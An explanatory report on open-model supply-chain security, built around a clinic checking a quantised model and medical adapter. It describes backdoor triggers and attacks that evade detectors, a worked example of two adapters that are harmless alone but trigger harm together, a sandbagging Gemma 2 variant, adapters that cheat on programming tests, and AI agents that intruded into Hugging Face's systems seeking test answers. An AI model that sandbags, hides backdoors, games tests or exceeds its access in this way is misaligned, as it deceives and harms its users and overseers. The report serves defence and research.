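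The method has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because even a clean model has ten prompts with the largest differences, and a person has to decide whether they suggest anything wrong. One attack designed to fool the method succeeded only when it also weakened the backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues tried only one general strategy.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger. The models were very small, with about 360 million parameters. When an attacker trained eight models to evade the method, the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, but it still came first in the ranking for at least one part of each model.

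### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal values. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), models switched to French or German after a trigger, and such features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger. Some features that detected it had no control over the behaviour, while turning off other features could prevent the switch.

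The investigator can also miss a trigger by looking for the wrong internal signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens that makes it switch from English to French. In the middle of the network, the trigger's signal takes a form unlike the model's usual representation of a language, so an investigator looking there for signs of French would miss it.

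Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger when they knew only the behaviour it causes. They considered triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Recognising a trigger while the model is running is easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which a simple classifier used the internal values of backdoored models to detect when they were about to behave badly, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The number of false alarms also depends on where the user sets the threshold. If 1% of ordinary notes raised an alarm, a clinic with 400 notes a day would have four extra notes to check, which is manageable. The paper warns that the signal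 might be missing in other model families or in backdoors trained to avoid detection.

### Cleaning by further training

"Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that training a model on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. As Haselhorst and colleagues recount, the study's backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning, training from human feedback, and adversarial training, which teaches a model to respond properly to prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better, so that later tests looked clean.

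More recent results are mixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without needing the trigger. In this method, researchers disturb a model's internal values to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to resist.

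*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a backdoored model to output its own trigger, which could give investigators a phrase to test. Other methods remove the parts of the network that seem responsible for the backdoor.

None of these methods offers a guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary gradient-based training. The result is theoretical, and such a network might look odd to someone who examined its weights. Zingg and colleagues conclude from the practical evidence that light fine-tuning does not reliably repair a model and that a robust repair would probably require retraining it.

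If the clinic cleaned its model, the result would be a new model with a new digest, and earlier test results would no longer apply to it. The clinic could check that the notes were still good, but unless it knew the trigger, it could not easily tell whether the backdoor was gone.

### Adapters that are harmless alone

An adapter is small, but it has plenty of room for a hidden behaviour. Nief and colleagues examined adapters with ranks below 64 and found that a single direction in each weight correction carried most of the animal preference. That is equivalent to an adapter of rank 1, and the clinic's adapter has rank 16. The models Haselhorst and colleagues tested included an adapted version of OLMo 3 that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for example by ending a program before the tests could fail.

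*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters among the risks of sharing models, and recommends signing updates, scanning adapters and repeating safety tests after each change. The clinic should run the safety tests on its own 4-bit model.

Testing each adapter separately is not enough if someone plans to combine them. The adapters' corrections to the weights simply add up, but the network then passes the results through steps that do not. Take a hidden unit that stays off until its input exceeds 1:

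| Adapters loaded | Input to the unit | Is the unit on? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | No |
| The first | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | No |
| The second | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | No |
| Both | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2 | Yes |

If this unit controlled a harmful response, neither adapter would cause it alone. An attacker could publish the two under different names, perhaps one for medical terms and one for formatting notes. Each could have a valid signature, a truthful lineage record and good test results.

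A hub can't test every combination. With 1,000 adapters for one base model, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The clinic needs to test only the combination it will use and should repeat the tests whenever it adds or replaces an adapter.

### Signing a test result

The adapter's record claims that it kept 97% of allergies in 500 private notes, which a stranger cannot check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could provide better evidence:

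1. The chip takes a digest of the test program.
2. The program takes digests of the base weights, the adapter, the chat template and the private notes.
3. It runs the test with fixed settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.
4. It calculates the score.
5. The TEE signs a statement that contains the digests, the settings and the score.

The clinic could compare the digests with its own files and learn the score without seeing any patient's notes. If the researcher had tested the adapter on the 16-bit weights, the digest would not match the clinic's 4-bit file, so the clinic would know the result was for a different model.

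Testing in a TEE should take only slightly longer. If a TEE slowed testing as little as it slowed fine-tuning, a one-hour test would take up to six minutes more.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The researcher would commit to the notes and prove that the named model produced the stated score on them. This would take far longer: at the fastest speed reported for proving the training of an adapter, 500 notes of 600 tokens each would take about 41 minutes. That estimate is rough because a test, unlike training, does not update weights, and the time also depends on the size of the model.

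If the weights and test notes are both public, the clinic can repeat the test, so it does not need either method. Signed results are most useful when the weights or the notes have to stay secret. Keeping the notes private also makes it harder for other publishers to train on them and get an artificially high score.

A signed score can still mislead. Suppose the 500 notes contain 500 allergies and the model keeps 485 of them. The 95% confidence interval is about 95.1% to 98.2%, so chance alone can change the score by a percentage point or more. A researcher who tested the same model on 20 different sets of notes could publish only the best result, which would typically be about 98.4% if the true rate were 97%. The signature would still be valid. The researcher could avoid suspicion of selective reporting by publishing the digest of the test notes in advance and recording every run in a transparency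 log.

The statement also doesn't show that the test notes resemble the clinic's, that the scoring program counts the right mistakes, or that the researcher kept the test notes out of the training data. An attested training record could reveal an exact copy of a test note, but not one with a few words changed.

Some models behave differently when someone tests them. Haselhorst and colleagues included a version of Gemma 2 that gave nearly random answers to multiple-choice questions unless a trigger was present, so an ordinary test would have badly underestimated its abilities. A backdoored model can do the opposite and perform well until its trigger appears. In both cases, the signed score would be accurate for the prompts in the test.

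## How a marketplace could combine these checks

No hub yet offers every check described so far, but a marketplace could combine most of them in one sequence, from when a publisher opens an account to when someone has to withdraw a faulty model. The table follows the clinic's two downloads (the volunteer's 4-bit copy and the researcher's adapter) through such a marketplace.

| Step | What the check establishes | Who does it | Does the tool exist? |
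|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Which login will sign, and that nobody else can ever take the account name | Hub | Domain checks exist; permanent names are missing on Hugging Face |
| Upload | The files are complete, and the record gives the digest of the base weights | Hub | Digests exist; a compulsory base digest is missing |
| Signing | One signature covers every file | Publisher signs, hub verifies | Exists; automatic signing at upload is a prototype |
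| Scanning | No hidden code, hostile template or extra bytes | Hub and security companies | Exists for pickle and known malware; outside researchers have done the rest |
| Re-derivation | The 4-bit file came from the stated 16-bit weights | Independent rebuilders | Researchers have done it by hand; a service is missing |
| Testing | How the 4-bit model and adapter behave together | Test laboratory or the clinic | Ordinary tests exist; hardware-signed results are a prototype |
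| Listing | Which of these claims someone has verified | Hub | Partly exists, as badges and scan results |
| Download | The files match the expected signer and digest | Clinic's software | Exists, but few people use it |
| Loading | No custom code runs, and the adapter meets the right base | Loading library | Safe loading exists; the base check is missing |
| Recall | Nobody has withdrawn the model | Clinic's software | Missing for models; exists for software updates |

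At enrolment, the hub needs to record the outside account, such as a GitHub login, that will sign the volunteer's files. The clinic can then compare that account with what the volunteer has published elsewhere. The hub does not need the volunteer's legal name. At upload, the hub could fill in the base model's digest itself if that model is on the same site, so the researcher would not have to look it up. The hub has to scan the files again after every change, as the Mir2k attack showed.

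One re-derivation can serve everyone who downloads the 4-bit model. Testing is harder to share, because the clinic may be the only user of its combination. A hub could test the most popular pairs, but the clinic would still have to try the model on its own notes.

These checks help only if the clinic's software uses the results. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub repositories for recurring ways of loading models that a security scanner had flagged. None of the patterns they found included a check of a digest or of the model's origin. When the code tested a condition before loading, it was usually to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the disk. The method keeps only the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that do make these checks.

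The same study looked more closely at 554 places where code loads a flagged model, and in 553 the code met the conditions for the flagged fault to take effect. In 261 of them the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. The researchers did not run any of this code, so they can't say how often it would do harm.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that many libraries download models through the same few functions, so a marketplace could put its checks there. If Hugging Face's download function refused a flagged model unless the user confirmed the choice, the rule would apply to thousands of programs whose developers had never thought about it.

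The clinic can also add a safeguard of its own, independent of the marketplace. A model that writes notes doesn't need the internet, so the clinic can block outgoing connections from the machine that runs it. A program that stole the clinic's passwords could not then send them out. In Infosecurity Magazine, Jeremy Powell, head of security at Sumo Logic, responded to the Diffusers flaws by listing control of outgoing traffic among the "unglamorous" defences that matter most.

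### Which checks would have worked?

The next table sets known incidents against these checks. The takeover of abandoned names was a demonstration by researchers, and the rest were real.

| Incident | What would probably have stopped it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, a false PyTorch component (2022) | Installing from PyTorch's own source with a recorded digest | A scan of model files |
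| Intern's interference with training at ByteDance (2024) | Access controls, or hardware that isolates the training | Any check that starts with the finished files |
| facebook-llama, a false Meta account | Comparing the account name with Meta's website; leaving custom code off | A signature from the account's owner |
| Takeover of abandoned account names (2025) | Never reissuing names; requesting a fixed commit | Checking the name alone |
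| False Privacy Filter (May 2026) | Following the link on OpenAI's site; keeping new accounts out of the rankings | Download counts, likes or a spelling check |
| Breach of Hugging Face (July 2026) | No check on models; publishers' signatures could have exposed altered files | Signatures made with keys the intruder had reached |
| Malware uploaded by an AI agent (November 2026) | Leaving custom code off | A pickle scan, for the second version |
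| Mir2k's GGUF files (November 2026) | Comparing the file's length with the end of its last tensor | Signatures and pickle scans |
| timdedid's GGUF files (November 2026) | Scanning templates; approving an agent's commands | Signatures and a check of the file's length |

In seven of the nine cases, whoever uploaded the files controlled the account and could have signed them. The easiest measures, such as disabling custom code and ignoring popularity, would have helped more than signatures.

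The table is weighted towards checks on code because researchers can find malicious code. Nobody can list an incident in which a backdoor in the weights went unnoticed, so the lack of such a row is not evidence that none has occurred.

### Should the author or the hub sign?

Few publishers sign their models when they have to do it themselves. In Google's experiment with Kaggle, the hub signed each upload automatically. OpenSSF explains that for this to work, a hub must become an identity provider, which vouches for its users when Sigstore issues a certificate. The hub must also keep a list of who may sign for each organisation.

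This gives nearly every model a signature, but the hub now controls both the files and the evidence about them. An intruder who took over the signing service could replace a model and sign the new version in its author's name. The public log would record this, but the author would have to notice it. Users can check a Kaggle signature in a notebook on the hub or on their own computer, but only checking on their own computer protects them from a compromised hub.

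An author who signs through a separate login avoids this danger. But a thief can still take over the author's account, and volunteers have nobody to help them recover it. Organisations must also decide which employees may sign. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that after an earlier intrusion, Hugging Face removed organisation-wide access tokens, partly to make actions easier to trace. Signing keys should likewise belong to individuals, because a key shared by ten people cannot show which of them released a model.

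The hub could sign every upload by default, to certify only that it received these bytes from this account at this time. Publishers of widely used models would add their own signature from outside the hub. The clinic could accept the hub's signature alone for an experiment but require both signatures for a model that handles patients' records.

### Open publishing or admission by review

An open hub lets the volunteer publish a useful 4-bit copy within minutes of finishing it. A reviewed catalogue would probably be safer, but it would need many reviewers. By theCUBE Research's figures, Hugging Face grew by about 530,000 models between January and August 2026, or about 2,500 a day. Spending half an hour on each new model would take about 156 reviewers working eight hours every day. They would catch copied descriptions and unexplained scripts, but half an hour is far too short to find a backdoor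 in the weights.

Review also gives the reviewer power over competitors and a reason to favour publishers it already knows. A curated catalogue may be less safe than it looks, as Unit 42 showed when it deployed its own code through Google's and Microsoft's services.

A hub could let anyone publish but restrict promotion. New accounts could upload files and share links, but their models would not appear in rankings until the scans had finished and some time had passed. The false Privacy Filter reached first place in under 18 hours, so even a delay of a few days would have kept it from most of its audience. Honest newcomers would miss a few days of attention, a small loss compared with being refused.

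### One label or several?

Most users will not read five separate results. A single mark of approval is simpler, but users can easily mistake its meaning. Google's green tick on Vertex AI meant that a model would run on the service, but a customer could have taken it as a sign of safety.

Separate labels can be accurate. For the clinic's 4-bit file they might read:

- signed by the volunteer's GitHub account;
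- re-derived by three independent rebuilders;
- no code found in the last scan, with its date;
- no test of this file with the medical adapter.

The last line matters most to the clinic, and a single label would have hidden it. Since it is hard to get anyone to read separate results, the hub could publish them in machine-readable form and let each buyer set a rule. The clinic's rule might require a signature, a re-derivation and its own test, while a hobbyist's might require only a clean scan. Each would see either "accept" or "refuse", with the reason. The hub would have to supply a sensible default rule, since most people will never change it.

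### Deposits, insurance and audits

Reputation cannot deter someone who has just opened an account. A deposit can, if the hub keeps the money when it catches a publisher cheating. With F for the future profits an honest publisher expects, B for the deposit and p for the chance of detection, honesty pays as long as the gain g from cheating satisfies

g ≤ p × (F + B)

A new account has an F close to zero. With p at 0.9, a deposit of €1,000 deters any fraud worth up to €900. With p at 0.05, the figure used earlier for a hidden backdoor, the same deposit deters only frauds worth up to €50. Deterring a €10,000 fraud would then take a deposit of €200,000.

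Deposits therefore suit faults that users find quickly, such as malicious loading code. They would drive away volunteers, who earn nothing from their models and might lose the money through a mistaken accusation. A hub could require deposits only from new accounts that want early promotion, and let a university or company pay on a volunteer's behalf. It would also need an independent party to decide disputes, because a hub that keeps forfeited deposits gains from finding people guilty.

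Insurance would compensate the clinic after a loss. Suppose a clinic has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a claim costing €2 million. Its average loss is €1,000 a year, and the premium would be that amount plus the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer covering 10,000 clinics with independent risks can expect about five claims a year. But if the clinics all use the same base model, a fault in that model could produce no claims for years and then thousands at once. Insurers tend to exclude losses of this kind or charge heavily to cover them. They would also struggle to set premiums, since nobody knows how common harmful models are.

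A paid audit is better suited to popular base models. An auditor paid by the publisher has a reason to please the publisher, but if each buyer pays instead, thousands of them pay for the same work. A shared fund would avoid both problems. If an audit costs €50,000, covering the 200 most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads, would cost €10 million. NVIDIA counts more than 200,000 companies that use Hugging Face, so the average cost would be about €50 per company. Every major release would need a new audit.

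The hub should pay for the cheaper checks, because scanning an upload once protects everyone who downloads it. The clinic should pay to test its own combination, since few others would benefit from those tests.

### How to trace a fault to later models

Suppose the base publisher discovers poisoned medical text in its training data. A recall could proceed like this:

1. The publisher signs a notice with the digests of the faulty files and a description of the fault.
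2. The hub finds exact copies by their digests, and sends the notice to other hubs so that they can do the same.
3. It follows lineage records to the quantised copies, adapters and merged models made from those files.
4. It compares the weights of models without records with the faulty base.
5. It marks each descendant as affected, possibly affected or cleared, and tells the owner why.
6. Users' software reads a signed list of withdrawn models before each start, and refuses an out-of-date list.

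Nguyen and colleagues give an idea of how far a fault can spread, starting with 16,977 models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026. Of these, 136 were the declared bases of 419 other models, 43 of which the scanner had also flagged. One model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications on Hugging Face, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. The scanner had not examined most of those 24, and only four had moved to the safetensors format.

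A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The model mentioned most often in the study is a test file that Hugging Face made. The child of a flagged model may be safe too, depending on the fault. If the fault is code in a pickle file, saving the weights in safetensors removes it, but poisoned weights may pass their fault on to the child. The notice therefore has to describe the fault.

The figure of 419 is almost certainly too low, because it relies on the optional base-model tag, which is often missing. If 40% of the links in a family tree are recorded, independently of one another, a search that follows them would find 40% of the children, 16% of the grandchildren and 6.4% of the next generation. Ancestry tests do not lose descendants this way, because a hub can compare each model directly with the faulty base. It would need to test only models with a compatible design.

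Programmers already get automatic warnings about faults in ordinary software packages. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models, and suggest publishing machine-readable notices of faults alongside AI-BOMs. A hub would have to guard against false notices, since a publisher could use one to get a competitor's model removed. It could show a warning as soon as it receives a credible report and block the model only after the publisher or an independent reviewer confirms the fault. If the report is of malware, the hub should block the model first and confirm afterward, because users' passwords can be stolen within a few hours.

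Even a good recall may not reach a machine that is already running the model. The clinic would have to check the list daily and decide in advance what its doctors should do if the model stops.

### Checking a model that runs elsewhere

If the clinic rented the model as an online service instead, it would have no file to hash. The provider could save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantised version without telling the clinic. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the listed model, then compares the two sets of answers.

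The comparison uses a similarity score for every pair of answers, based on how many characters match at the same positions:

difference = average within set A + average within set B − 2 × average between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. If answers within each set have an average similarity of 0.60 but answers from different sets only 0.57, the difference is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.06. To find out whether that could be chance, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

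The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A provider may have used another number format or made a mistake in the settings, so a difference does not prove fraud.

Suppose the tester accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10 of 100 services have altered their model. One round of tests would catch about eight of them and wrongly accuse four or five honest services. If the tester accused only services that failed two independent rounds, it would still catch about six, and there would be about one false accusation for every four surveys of 100 services.

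A provider can evade the test by recognising its prompts or by sending only some customers to the cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting quantised substitutes and services that mix models.

Providers who cooperate can offer stronger evidence. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the provider sends a compact summary of the model's internal values with each answer. A checker repeats the calculation with the listed weights and compares the summaries. The paper reports no false alarms and no missed substitutions in its experiments, but the checker needs the weights and a suitable GPU. A trusted execution environment could instead sign the digest of the model that produced each answer, which would also work for secret weights.

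### Depending on one hub

Hugging Face would be the obvious place to build such a marketplace, but two events in 2026 showed the risks of relying on it alone. In July, intruders reached part of its internal systems and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are web applications published by users). It says it verified that its own container images and software packages were clean.

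Hugging Face makes a weaker claim about models than about packages. It looked for signs of tampering in the models and found none, but it does not claim to have compared every model with a clean copy. Dubach draws a similar distinction in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* about the company's later report, which found no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped. That finding does not establish that the intruder could not have made one.

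The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help confirm what its models had done on Hugging Face's network. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers to a security test. They had no apparent use for altered models, so the outcome gives little reassurance about an intruder who wants to alter them.

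If the clinic had recorded the digest of its 4-bit model in June, it could check its own copy without waiting for an investigation by hashing the file again and comparing the two digests. A clinic that first downloaded the model in August would need a signature made with a key that was never on Hugging Face's systems.

In September, NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA's chips. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, and that the US Justice Department has asked whether it would give NVIDIA control of a basic distribution point for AI. Jensen Huang, who made the promise of openness, has since resigned as chief executive, according to Mint's *What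 would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

There are good arguments for NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue, and it can afford scanning and testing on a scale that Hugging Face may not be able to. But it also calls itself the largest contributor of open models to the site, so it would be judging its competitors' models along with its own. Rival chip makers will probably hesitate before relying on the hub, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before. He has also called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

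One company could run the hub, publish many of its models and make the chips that sign statements about training and testing. A fault or a dishonest decision at that company would then affect checks that are supposed to be independent of each other. Governments could also interfere. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* quotes a warning in NVIDIA's regulatory filing that official restrictions may affect the platform.

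Buyers can reduce this dependence if publishers' keys, the transparency log and the recall list stay under separate control, and if other sites keep copies of important models. The signatures would remain valid wherever the files came from. Copying every model would be expensive, but copying the few hundred most popular would be manageable, and an organisation like the clinic needs copies of only the models it uses.

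### Who is liable in the EU?

Two European laws divide responsibility differently. The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. Its new version treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties, which regulators enforce with fines. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

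Both laws largely spare open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. In the clinic's case, this would probably lead to the following results:

| Party | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer quantiser | Exempt if the work is not commercial | Exempt on the same condition |
| University researcher | Probably exempt, unless the adapter is part of a commercial activity | Probably exempt |
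| Base publisher | Depends on whether the free release is commercial | Depends on whether the company makes money from the model |
| Hub | Usually not liable for hosting alone | Hosting alone does not count as putting a product on the market |
| Company that sells a product containing the model | Liable, including for defects in free components | Must check its components and deal with vulnerabilities |
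| Clinic that builds the system for itself | Could count as the manufacturer | Probably outside the main duties if it supplies the system to nobody |

A free model is not always exempt. Under the directive, a publisher that asks for personal data in return may be acting commercially, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Some licences also restrict use too much to count as open source. Neither law makes clear whether a bare file of weights is software. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. The Act does not apply to products covered by EU medical device rules.

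The clinic is the most exposed to liability. If the model leaves out an allergy and a patient is harmed, the patient may be unable to claim from the volunteer or the researcher under the directive. The clinic assembled the system and put it to use, so it could face that claim as well as any claim for medical negligence. It could reduce this risk by buying a finished product from a company that accepts responsibility for the whole system.

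A hub may also be liable to an injured person if it lets consumers buy from traders, presents a product as its own and can't identify a responsible supplier within a month of a request. A prominent label with the hub's name on it might strengthen such a claim, which gives hubs another reason to state exactly what they have checked.

Signed records would also matter in court. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume the product was defective if the company doesn't. A clinic that kept the digests, signatures and test results for its exact combination could show which files it ran and what it knew about them. Without those records, it might be unable to prove that someone else caused the fault.
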